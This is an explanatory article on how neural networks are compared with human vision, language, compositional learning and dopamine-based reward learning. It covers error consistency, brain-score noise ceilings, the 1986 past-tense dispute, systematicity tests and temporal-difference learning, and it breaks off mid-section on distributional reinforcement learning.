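# Neural networks as models of separate human mental functions, and what their success says about human-level AI

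## What it means for a network to model part of the mind

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a great many numerical settings. Engineers build such networks to label photographs, transcribe speech, write text and play games. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use them as models of the mind. They take a network that performs a human task, such as recognising objects, and check whether it behaves as people do and whether its internal activity resembles activity in a brain. In 2014, networks trained to name objects predicted the responses of cells in monkeys' visual cortex, and researchers have since made the same comparison for hearing, language, memory and several other abilities.

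If networks match people at seeing, hearing and following a sentence, does that show how far off a human-level system is, meaning a single AI system that matches an ordinary educated adult in every broad mental ability? One could read these successes as a measure of progress toward such a system, or as only weak evidence about it because each covers just a part of the mind. The answer depends largely on what "match" means, and researchers use the word in at least four different senses.

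### Units, weights and training

A network consists of simple units, each holding a number. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The units form layers; the first takes in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a score for each possible label. The pattern of activity across a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

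Training sets the network's weights. The designer chooses a training objective, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that number, adjusts the weight to lower it, and repeats this over many examples. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*). Large language models start with a different objective, predicting the next word or word fragment from those before it. This needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer.

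Neither objective mentions the brain. A network is called task-optimised if it learns a task this way and researchers compare it with people or brains only afterwards. It appeals as a model because nobody built the resemblance in. Wichmann and Geirhos stress that, despite the name "neural", the units are a highly simplified version of real neurons and leave out most of their dynamics and intricate connections.

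### Parts of the mind

Modelling one part of the mind makes sense only if the mind has parts. In *Modularity*, Samuels (2026) says a core assumption of cognitive science is that human abilities depend on a system that decomposes into specific components. A subsystem is a part of human cognition with its own function, such as recognising objects or understanding sentences, and often its own brain areas. A faculty, such as memory or attention, is broader.

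Some of the best evidence that mental functions are separate comes from brain damage. People with prosopagnosia, which can follow an injury to the underside of the temporal lobe, cannot recognise familiar faces. Many of them can still name objects and read, and they recognise the same people by voice. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he spoke normally and kept his intelligence. Over several days he also got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Prosopagnosia alone doesn't prove that recognising faces and recognising objects are separate functions, since faces might simply be harder to recognise and so be affected first. But neurologists have also described a man who could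 recognise faces but not objects, and difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns.

Healthy people provide evidence too. In 1960 Bela Julesz made pairs of random dot patterns, identical except for a central square that he shifted slightly in one of them. Each pattern looks like noise on its own, but a viewer shown one pattern in each eye sees a square floating in space. The visual system can therefore work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images alone. The neuroscientist David Marr, describing the experiment in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), concluded that perception contains "independent modules" that researchers can study separately.

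### What a system computes, and how

Marr also distinguished between describing what a system computes and describing how it does so, and most later arguments about networks and brains depend on this distinction. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he separated four levels of description: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. His 1982 book reduced these to three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (how it is physically built).

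Marr used a cash register as one of his examples. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the bill. A register with gears and a register with a chip share that description but hardly anything else. Similarly, a network and a person that give the same answers may be alike only at the computational level.

The top level is unusually easy to state for a network because people wrote down its training objective. Ku and colleagues show how much that objective can explain. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer ones have since overtaken, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in text. A procedure that counted the letters one by one would have no reason to be more accurate for round numbers.

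### Four standards of success

Claims that a network "matches" some human function fall under four standards. In rising order of strength they are:

1. Capability match: the network does the task as well as people do.
2. Error-pattern match: the network finds the same items hard and makes the same mistakes as people.
3. Neural predictivity: a simple function of the network's activity, usually a linear one, predicts how a brain responds to new inputs.
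4. Mechanism match: the network reaches its output by the same steps as the brain, so that interventions on both have the same effects.

The claims are ordered by how much each implies about the inside of the system. A claim that implies more can be true even when one that implies less is false. For example, a network can predict brain responses fairly well while making mistakes quite unlike a human's.

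A network can meet the first standard and fail the next, as tests with silhouettes show. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 vision models 80 filled-in outlines of objects, without texture or inner detail, and asked them to choose one of 16 labels for each. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 matched the people's pattern of mistakes as closely as the people matched one another's.

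The measure behind that comparison is error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a network agree on an image when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right on 80 images out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A network that never errs gets a κ of zero because it has no mistakes to share, so past a certain point, greater skill can make a network less like a person.

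For years the gap seemed to hold across networks. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on distorted images, in which even the best networks agreed with people about half as well as people agreed among themselves. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with distorted images, the κ between models and people was still 0.15 to 0.45. The four exceptions that Athreya and Malladi found, all closed commercial models and led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, show that a model can be highly accurate and still make human-like errors. But the test was small, with eighty silhouettes and ten observers, and the models' rankings on the study's other grouping tasks agreed only weakly with one another. Outside vision, the problems people find hard can be easy for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 models on 19 kinds of problem, and the accuracy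 of the two groups correlated at −0.64. The models did best on mathematical and algorithmic problems and worst on visual ones.

### How researchers measure neural predictivity

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a network or a brain works inside, so many researchers compare their internal activity directly. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) applied the standard procedure for this comparison to more than 600 networks and eight sets of brain recordings. One set of recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset, was made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity. Eight people each looked at roughly 9,000 or more photographs, most of them three times.

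1. Record the response y of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) to each image, and average over repeats.
2. Feed the same images to the network and read off the activity z of one layer.
3. On a training set of images, fit a linear map from network to brain, ŷ = Wz + b. The weights W and offset b are those that make the sum of (y − ŷ)² + α‖W‖² as small as possible.
4. Use the fitted map to predict the responses to images that played no part in the fitting. In the Natural Scenes Dataset these are about 1,000 pictures that all the participants saw.
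5. Correlate predicted with measured responses across those images, which gives r.
6. Divide r by the noise ceiling c, and average over voxels.

The term α‖W‖² in step 3 penalises large weights, and fitting with this penalty is called ridge regression. A layer can produce tens of thousands of numbers per image, but the experiment has only a few thousand images, so without the penalty the map could fit the training data perfectly by memorising noise. The map is linear because a more flexible one could do much of the computing itself, and the score would then no longer measure the network. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) uses the same method with sound clips instead of images.

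Step 6 needs more explanation. A brain does not respond identically when the same picture comes round again, and the scanner adds noise of its own, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it for the simplest case, where a voxel's true response has variance S across images, the noise has variance N, and the experimenters average n repeats:

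c = √( S / (S + N/n) )

If a network's raw correlation with a voxel is 0.35 and the ceiling is 0.50, its normalised score is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Squaring that score gives 0.49, the share of the variance any model could explain that this network accounts for. Papers report either figure. Gokce and colleagues divide the correlations, while *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) squares first and divides by a ceiling in units of variance. A score of 0.70 in one paper and 0.49 in another may therefore describe equally good models.

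The example also shows why raw scores mislead. A ceiling of 0.50 means that the noise has three times the variance of the signal. If that ceiling came from single presentations, averaging twelve would raise it to 0.89, and the same network's raw correlation would rise from 0.35 to about 0.63. Ceilings also vary with the recording method. Gokce and colleagues list average ceilings ranging from 0.98 for electrodes in monkey cortex to 0.30 for one set of human scalp recordings.

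Researchers cannot observe the ceiling directly, so they estimate it, often by splitting the repeats into two halves and correlating the halves. The resulting reliability is the maximum share of variance a model can explain, and its square root is the maximum correlation. A literature survey in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers usually mistake the reliability itself for the maximum correlation. If the 0.50 in the example were such a reliability, the correct ceiling for the correlation would be 0.71, and the network would explain about a quarter of the explainable variance instead of half.

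Maier and colleagues found a further bias in the same direction. When the "repeats" come from different people, whose brains differ, the common estimators put the ceiling too low, which inflates every model's normalised score. This may be why some published scores exceed 100 percent of the ceiling. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which in the example would be 0.35 to 0.70. That wide range is a fair guide to how precisely one should read many published brain scores. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the map on more images also steadily raised scores, even though the networks were unchanged.

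Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares a network with the brain without fitting a map between them. The researcher measures how different the brain's responses are to each pair of images, which gives a table of 4,950 differences for 100 images, then makes the same table from a network layer and correlates the two. If a dog and a wolf produce similar patterns in the brain, and a dog and a teapot do not, the same should be true in a good model. The method suits small experiments because there are no weights to estimate, but in its basic form it counts every unit equally, including those with no counterpart in the brain. Brain alignment is the general name for scores from both this method and fitted maps.

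### From prediction to mechanism

Predicting neural activity well does not show that a network works as the brain does. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the motions of the planets well but rested on a false theory. They also cite networks trained on simulated orbits, which predicted those orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that the networks had not learned Newton's laws, although those laws had generated every training example. Marr had made a similar complaint about recording from neurons. He wrote that finding a cell that fires only for one's grandmother would show that it exists, "but not why or even how such a thing may be constructed".

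In their large comparison, Gokce and colleagues found that networks with quite different internal designs scored similarly once they had trained on enough data. The networks may converge on a common way of representing images, as the study suggests. But if different designs get nearly the same score, we can't use that score to tell which of them, if any, follows the brain's own steps.

Intervention is a stronger test than correlation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a formal version of this test for comparing a network with an algorithm. The network's states must map onto the algorithm's so that changing a state in one has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the other. For a network and a brain, the equivalent test would be to disturb corresponding parts of each and compare the results. Neuroscientists can switch groups of neurons on and off with light,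 and computer scientists can overwrite the activity of chosen units in a network. If disabling the units that best predict a face-selective brain area ruined a network's recognition of faces but spared its recognition of objects, the network would have partly reproduced prosopagnosia.

Some researchers dispute the idea that prediction and understanding compete. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that several simple, interpretable models of visual areas failed to predict the activity of neurons there. A model that gets the data wrong explains little, and perhaps no simple model of visual cortex is correct.

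### From parts to a whole

A human-level system only has to meet the weakest of the four standards, as long as it does so across all faculties. It doesn't have to make human mistakes or have brain-like activity, so brain scores are at most indirect evidence about how far off such a system is. They would be stronger evidence if they showed a shared mechanism, because a network that worked as people do could be expected to handle unfamiliar situations as people do, while a capability match on a test covers only what was in the test.

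How the mind divides also matters. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 account Samuels calls the most influential, thought that modules are roughly the perceptual systems and that they pass their results to central systems, which reason and decide. If he is right, networks could match every module without modelling the central systems. Many evolutionary psychologists believe instead that the mind consists largely, or even entirely, of specialised parts. On their view, counting the parts that networks match comes closer to measuring how much of the mind they match, though someone would still have to get the parts to work together.

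## Rules, exceptions and new combinations: from the past-tense dispute of 1986 to the present

Long before anyone compared deep networks with brain recordings, psychologists argued about a small network that formed the past tense of English verbs. Children learn the past tense in an odd order. They begin by correctly using a few past forms, mostly of common irregular verbs, such as *came*, *got* and *went*. As they learn more verbs, they start to say *comed* and *goed*, and only later return to *came* and *went*. Adults don't say *goed*, so children can't be copying it. Many psychologists concluded that children had worked out the rule "add *-ed*" and were applying it too widely.

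Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered another explanation. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, not from the rule. To show that verbs could work like this, they built a network that contained no rule and still went through the same stages as a child learning the past tense.

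### How the network learned

The network had a single layer of adjustable weights connecting 460 input units, which coded the sound of a verb's base form, to 460 output units, which coded the sound of its past tense. Words vary in length and the order of their sounds matters, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping triples of phonemes (single speech sounds). With # marking the edge of a word, *cat* becomes #ka, kat and at#. The nearly 43,000 possible triples were too many for the computers of the time, so each unit stood for a triple of broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The middle of *came* activates that unit, as do parts of many other words. What the network learned about one verb therefore carried over to verbs that sounded like it.

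Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and came on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, every weight from an active input rose by one. If it came on when it should have stayed off, those weights fell by one.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. Then they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs, but with the new verbs added it began to regularise the irregular ones. Until about the thirtieth pass, its *-ed* forms for the common irregular verbs were stronger than the correct forms. After that, the correct forms gradually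 became the stronger ones.

This happens because all the verbs share the same weights. Ten verbs are few enough for the network to store each one more or less separately. Once four verbs in five are regular, nearly every correction pushes the weights toward *-ed*, overriding what the network had learned about the exceptions. When the network gets the regular verbs almost right, they produce few further corrections, and the remaining errors on irregular verbs can adjust the weights. As in children's speech, the network's errors like *wented* also became more common relative to errors like *goed* as learning went on.

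The final test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had not been trained on. It got over 90 percent of their sound features right, but this measure is generous because most of a verb's sound stays the same in the past tense. When the network could produce any string of sounds, the correct form was its only clear answer for 48 of the 72 regular verbs and one of several for another 12. For six it had no clear answer. It also produced both *wept* and *weeped*, and both *clung* and *clinged*. Kindergarten and first-grade children made mistakes too in a 1958 study by Jean Berko, giving the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. But a child is unlikely to say *membled* for *mailed* or *toureder* for *toured*, as the network did.

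### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988 Pinker and Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units explain the mind. Some of their objections concerned how the network coded sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". The two words contain the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It also could not give *ring* and *wring* their different past tenses, *rang* and *wrung*, because the two verbs sound the same and it received only sounds. But it could learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing the sounds of every word.

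Pinker and Prince also attacked the network's most impressive result, its child-like errors. The share of regular verbs in training jumped from 20 to 80 percent after the tenth pass, and the errors began at that point. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively. Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of children's speech and found no such jump in the share of regular verbs when the errors began. If they were right, the network's errors had a different cause from children's.

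Evidence from invented verbs also counted against the network. Adults readily accept *splung* as the past tense of *spling*, which resembles *cling* and *sting*, but they don't accept *nust* for *nist*. Irregular patterns therefore spread by similarity, as they would in a network. The regular ending doesn't seem to depend on similarity, since people add *-ed* to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as reliably as to *plip*. In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, both regular and irregular forms depended strongly on similarity to known verbs.

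The dispute was partly about what a network's success would show. In a reply to a critic, Pinker and Prince denied ever claiming that such networks couldn't in principle learn the past tense. Their question was whether people learn it that way. Prince and Pinker (1988) added that connectionists had to choose between defending a particular kind of network that makes its own testable predictions and appealing to networks in general, which can compute almost anything but explain nothing until someone says which rules they implement. In terms of Marr's levels, a network of the second sort might be only the hardware on which a rule runs.

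Connectionists had a good answer to the idea that rules cover the regular verbs and memory covers the rest. *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) describes the past tense as "quasiregular", meaning that it has a main pattern and other forms deviate from it to different degrees. *Kept* changes the vowel of *keep* but ends in the same *t* sound as *walked*, while *went* shares no sounds with *go*. A single system that learns partial patterns explains in-between cases like *kept* more naturally than a rule with a list of exceptions does.

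### The same test with newer networks

Many of the 1988 objections concerned a network with one layer of weights and an awkward code for sounds. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) repeated the past-tense task with an encoder-decoder network, the kind that translation software then used. One half reads the verb one sound at a time and the other half writes the past tense the same way, so the network doesn't need to code words as triples of sounds. They concluded that such networks escape most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task, and reported human-like responses to invented verbs.

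This second claim didn't hold up well. Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, trained the same model repeatedly and found that its correlation with human judgements changed from one run to the next. When they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant, the model still fit human judgements less well than an older rule-based model did. By 2019, then, networks could form past tenses well enough to meet the capability standard, but their responses to new verbs did not follow people's reliably enough to meet the standard for error patterns.

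### The systematicity argument

Pinker and Prince had criticised one network. In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that networks in general are the wrong kind of theory of thought. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. Nobody who speaks English natively understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".
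2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. Someone who memorised English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one of these sentences without the other.
3. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals: if you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can teach it to choose the reverse.
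4. The best explanation is that both thoughts are made of the same parts, arranged differently. A mind that can build one from JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL can build the other.
5. Connectionist networks don't need such parts. A network might have one unit for John-as-lover and an unrelated unit for John-as-loved, and then having the first thought would not guarantee having the second.
6. So at the level of thoughts the mind is not a connectionist network.

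The conclusion does not limit what networks can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, and thought the brain might well be such a network. *Systematicity Redux* (2009) presents their challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a language of thought out of units is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

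Several of these steps can be disputed. Human thought may be less systematic than step 1 claims, and step 4 depends on there being no better explanation. Step 5 also needs a comparison, because symbolic systems can have gaps too. A grammar could forbid "the girl" from coming first, for example. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant this but reply that a symbolic system needs an extra rule to create the gap, whereas a network needs something extra to avoid it. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist of the 1980s, accepted that networks need something extra and included it in the design of the networks he proposed. They combine a pattern for each role (lover, loved) with a pattern for whoever fills it, which gives them something like the parts of a sentence.

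### Learning to combine from practice

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to obtain systematicity from training alone. They used a small standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. In each episode, the network received up to 14 examples of phrases with their meanings and a new phrase to interpret. The words changed meaning between episodes, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn how to pick up a language from examples. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality. After training, they froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had never seen.

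Twenty-five people learned the same test language. Its phrases are strings of invented words and their meanings are rows of coloured circles. In one version, *dax* means red, *wif* green and *lug* blue. The other words are instructions:

- *fep* repeats the colour before it three times, so *dax fep* is red red red.
- *blicket* puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so *wif blicket dax* is green red green.
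- *kiki* swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so *dax kiki lug* is blue red.

In *wif blicket dax kiki lug*, the examples show that *kiki* applies last. To its left, *wif blicket dax* gives green red green, and to its right, *lug* gives blue. *Kiki* swaps the two sides, giving blue green red green. Another colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, and some test phrases combined it with the instruction words. A child who learns *skip* and immediately understands *skip backwards* does something similar.

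People gave the correct row of circles 80.7 percent of the time. The network was right in 82.4 percent of its sampled answers, and its best run got every item right when Lake and Baroni took only its most probable answers. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. Both made two characteristic errors. They sometimes gave every word its own circle, as if none were an instruction. This made up 24.4 percent of people's errors and 56.3 percent of the network's. They also sometimes kept the colours in the order of the words where *kiki* should have swapped them, which made up 23.3 percent of people's errors on *kiki* phrases and 13.8 percent of the network's.

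The similar errors are weaker evidence than they look, because Lake and Baroni had mixed these kinds of error into the training answers at about the rate people made them. A version of the network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well, and a rule-based model with the same human biases predicted them about as well as the full network did. The network had a clear advantage on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, it predicted other participants' guesses better than the rule-based model did.

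Lake and Baroni wrote that their result met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also acknowledged that the method works when a new language resembles those in training but doesn't help the network generalize beyond them. On a standard test that requires longer outputs than those in training, the network failed every time.

### What the critics found

Later work found failures on much easier tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the network trained only on correct answers, kept the test language and its examples, and changed only the phrase to interpret. Of 100 random phrases, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. Its accuracy on one phrase was 62 percent when the word it had seen only in isolation meant green and 16 percent when that word meant yellow, although a rule that applies to any colour should work equally well for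 both. The network also could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once, because every rule in its training had produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, those networks could not reliably repeat a colour four times, even though their training had included repeating one three and five times.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the transformer. It answered 95.2 percent of new questions correctly on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test languages used combinations of rule types that had already occurred in training. They then gave it examples of two familiar rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps their order, and asked it to apply them in the order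 reverse, keep, reverse. It got none of these right. When they asked for the inner part and the outer step separately, it answered both correctly in 98.8 percent of cases. On the full phrase, it mostly behaved as if all three steps used the reversing rule. Lake and Baroni's stated limit does not explain this failure, because the rules, the lengths and the type of episode were all within the range of training.

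These results are strong evidence against the claim that the network had learned general rules. They are weaker evidence against the network as a model of people, because nobody has tested people on the same phrases. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge this. Goodale and Mascarenhas suspect that people would do much better, and it would be strange if someone who understood three and five repetitions could not understand four. But people also failed about a fifth of the original items, and only an experiment can show where they would fail on the new ones.

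Goodale and Mascarenhas have a deeper objection that no test score could answer. Imagine a language with only four sentences. A mind could store them as a list and behave systematically, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four and nobody has just three, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) proposes a slightly different standard. One network that combines words systematically would not contradict their argument, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. By that standard, Lake and Baroni were attempting the right thing, but the failures within the training range show that their method isn't yet reliable.

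A human-level system needs only to reproduce human behaviour, but the experiments suggest that a network may do this unreliably. It may combine familiar pieces well when it has been trained on similar combinations, yet fail without warning on others, even when it has learned every piece. The experiments don't settle how serious this problem is for large language models, whose training covers vastly more combinations than that of a network with 1.4 million weights. GPT-4 scored 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023 without special training for it, but that score is three years old.

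### A child's share of experience

The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment needed no practice languages, whereas the network needed 100,000 episodes. Lake and Baroni agree that children don't learn this way, though they suggest that children may also get better at combining words through practice. Other researchers have tested learning more directly by giving networks roughly the input a child gets.

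In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking life, with transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to give matching representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different representations to mismatched frames and words. The researchers then gave it a word such as *ball* and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 percent.

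So a network can learn to connect some words to things from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. But the test covered only 22 categories, nearly all of them names for things. The network also received transcripts, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. On photographs of objects from outside the child's surroundings, its accuracy fell to about 35 percent.

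The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much grammar a network can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, roughly the upper limit of what a child hears by the age of 13, or on 10 million in a stricter category. In the first year the best entries outscored some models that had trained on trillions of words. A network evidently doesn't need that much text to learn grammar, at least as these tests measure it. In 2024, however, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, though one might expect pictures to help. Scores also rose with the amount of computation, partly because many entrants trained on the same text repeatedly. A child hears each sentence once, and for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

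Commercial models still learn from far more text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). That is more than 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by 13, even at a generous estimate of 100 million. Some of the difference reflects how much else Qwen3 learned, including over a hundred languages, programming and a great deal of specialist knowledge. But most children speak fluently long before 13, when they have heard far fewer words. They also see, touch and get answers to their questions, which a word count leaves out. The BabyLM results suggest that knowledge of the world accounts for more of the gap than grammar does. In 2024, even the best small models did only a little better than guessing on a test of everyday facts about objects and people.

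## Learning from reward: dopamine and prediction errors since 1997

The networks in the past-tense dispute learned from correct answers, but people and animals learn much of what they know without being given them. A rat in a maze either finds food or doesn't, with no direct sign of which turn was wrong. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns only from rewards, which often come long after the actions that earned them. One of its algorithms, temporal-difference (TD) learning, also became the standard account of dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across much of the rest of the brain.

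### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced TD learning in the 1980s, drawing on experiments with animals. One such experiment shows an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that food follows a light. The experimenter then plays a sound with the light, and food still follows. The rat learns little or nothing about the sound. The light already predicted the food, so the food was no surprise. Learning seems to depend on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before.

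TD learning gives each moment a value V, an estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The algorithm then adds a fraction of δ to V(current). Because the equation includes the value of the next moment, the algorithm can correct its predictions at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome.

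Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits through a short pause and gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change the value by half the error's size. Nothing predicts when the light will come on, so the value before the light stays at about zero. The errors are then:

| Moment | First trial | Second trial | After full learning | After full learning, juice omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
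| Light comes on | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Pause begins | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial all values are zero, so the only error occurs when the juice arrives. That error raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the pause produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light. Eventually the pause has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9. The juice now produces no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), but the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

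### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons follow this pattern. In the experiments they reviewed, monkeys learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again fired a burst after it.

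The 1997 paper compared the shapes of simulated and recorded curves. Later tests were stricter. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, describes an experiment in which monkeys worked through several steps to earn several rewards, and their dopamine neurons' responses closely followed the size of the TD error at each step. The algorithm also predicts that the error moves gradually back from reward to cue, as in the second column of the table. Researchers had failed to find this movement until Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported it in mice in 2022.

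Some experiments have tested whether dopamine signals cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with rats, but used light to switch on the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they normally would not. The artificial error signal had the effect that the theory predicts for a real one, which comes close to the standard for a mechanism match.

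But the error is a single number, so it can show whether things went better or worse than expected, not what was better or worse about them. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They also had to assume that the brain keeps a separate record of the light for each moment after it appears, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how it does so.

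The performance of artificial systems also depends heavily on these other parts. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind used TD errors to train a network on Atari video games. The network played many of them as well as a professional games tester, but only after about 38 days of play per game, compared with two hours for the tester. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 of the games after two hours of play on each, largely because it also learned a model of the game and used that model to plan.

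### Evidence in people

Researchers can rarely record from human dopamine neurons, so most of the evidence in people comes from brain imaging. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed imaging studies and found consistent responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to cultural objects. But fMRI measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and each voxel averages over many neurons. Drug studies provide more direct evidence. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that people who had taken L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, learned to choose the more rewarding option more often than people who had taken a drug that blocks dopamine receptors.

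In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from midbrain neurons in ten people having surgery for Parkinson's disease. The patients played a card game for virtual money, and the cells that were probably dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. This agrees with the results in monkeys, but Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so the surviving cells may not be typical. TD models also fit people's choices in simple card games, but this is weak evidence about dopamine.

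### Learning a range of rewards

In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons signal roughly the same error, measured from the same average expected reward. Machine-learning researchers later found that systems often learn better when they predict the probability of each possible reward, a method called distributional reinforcement learning. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine neurons work this way in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*.

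The method uses many predictors in place of one, and each has its own learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 2 or 6 with equal probability. A predictor settles where its upward and downward corrections balance:

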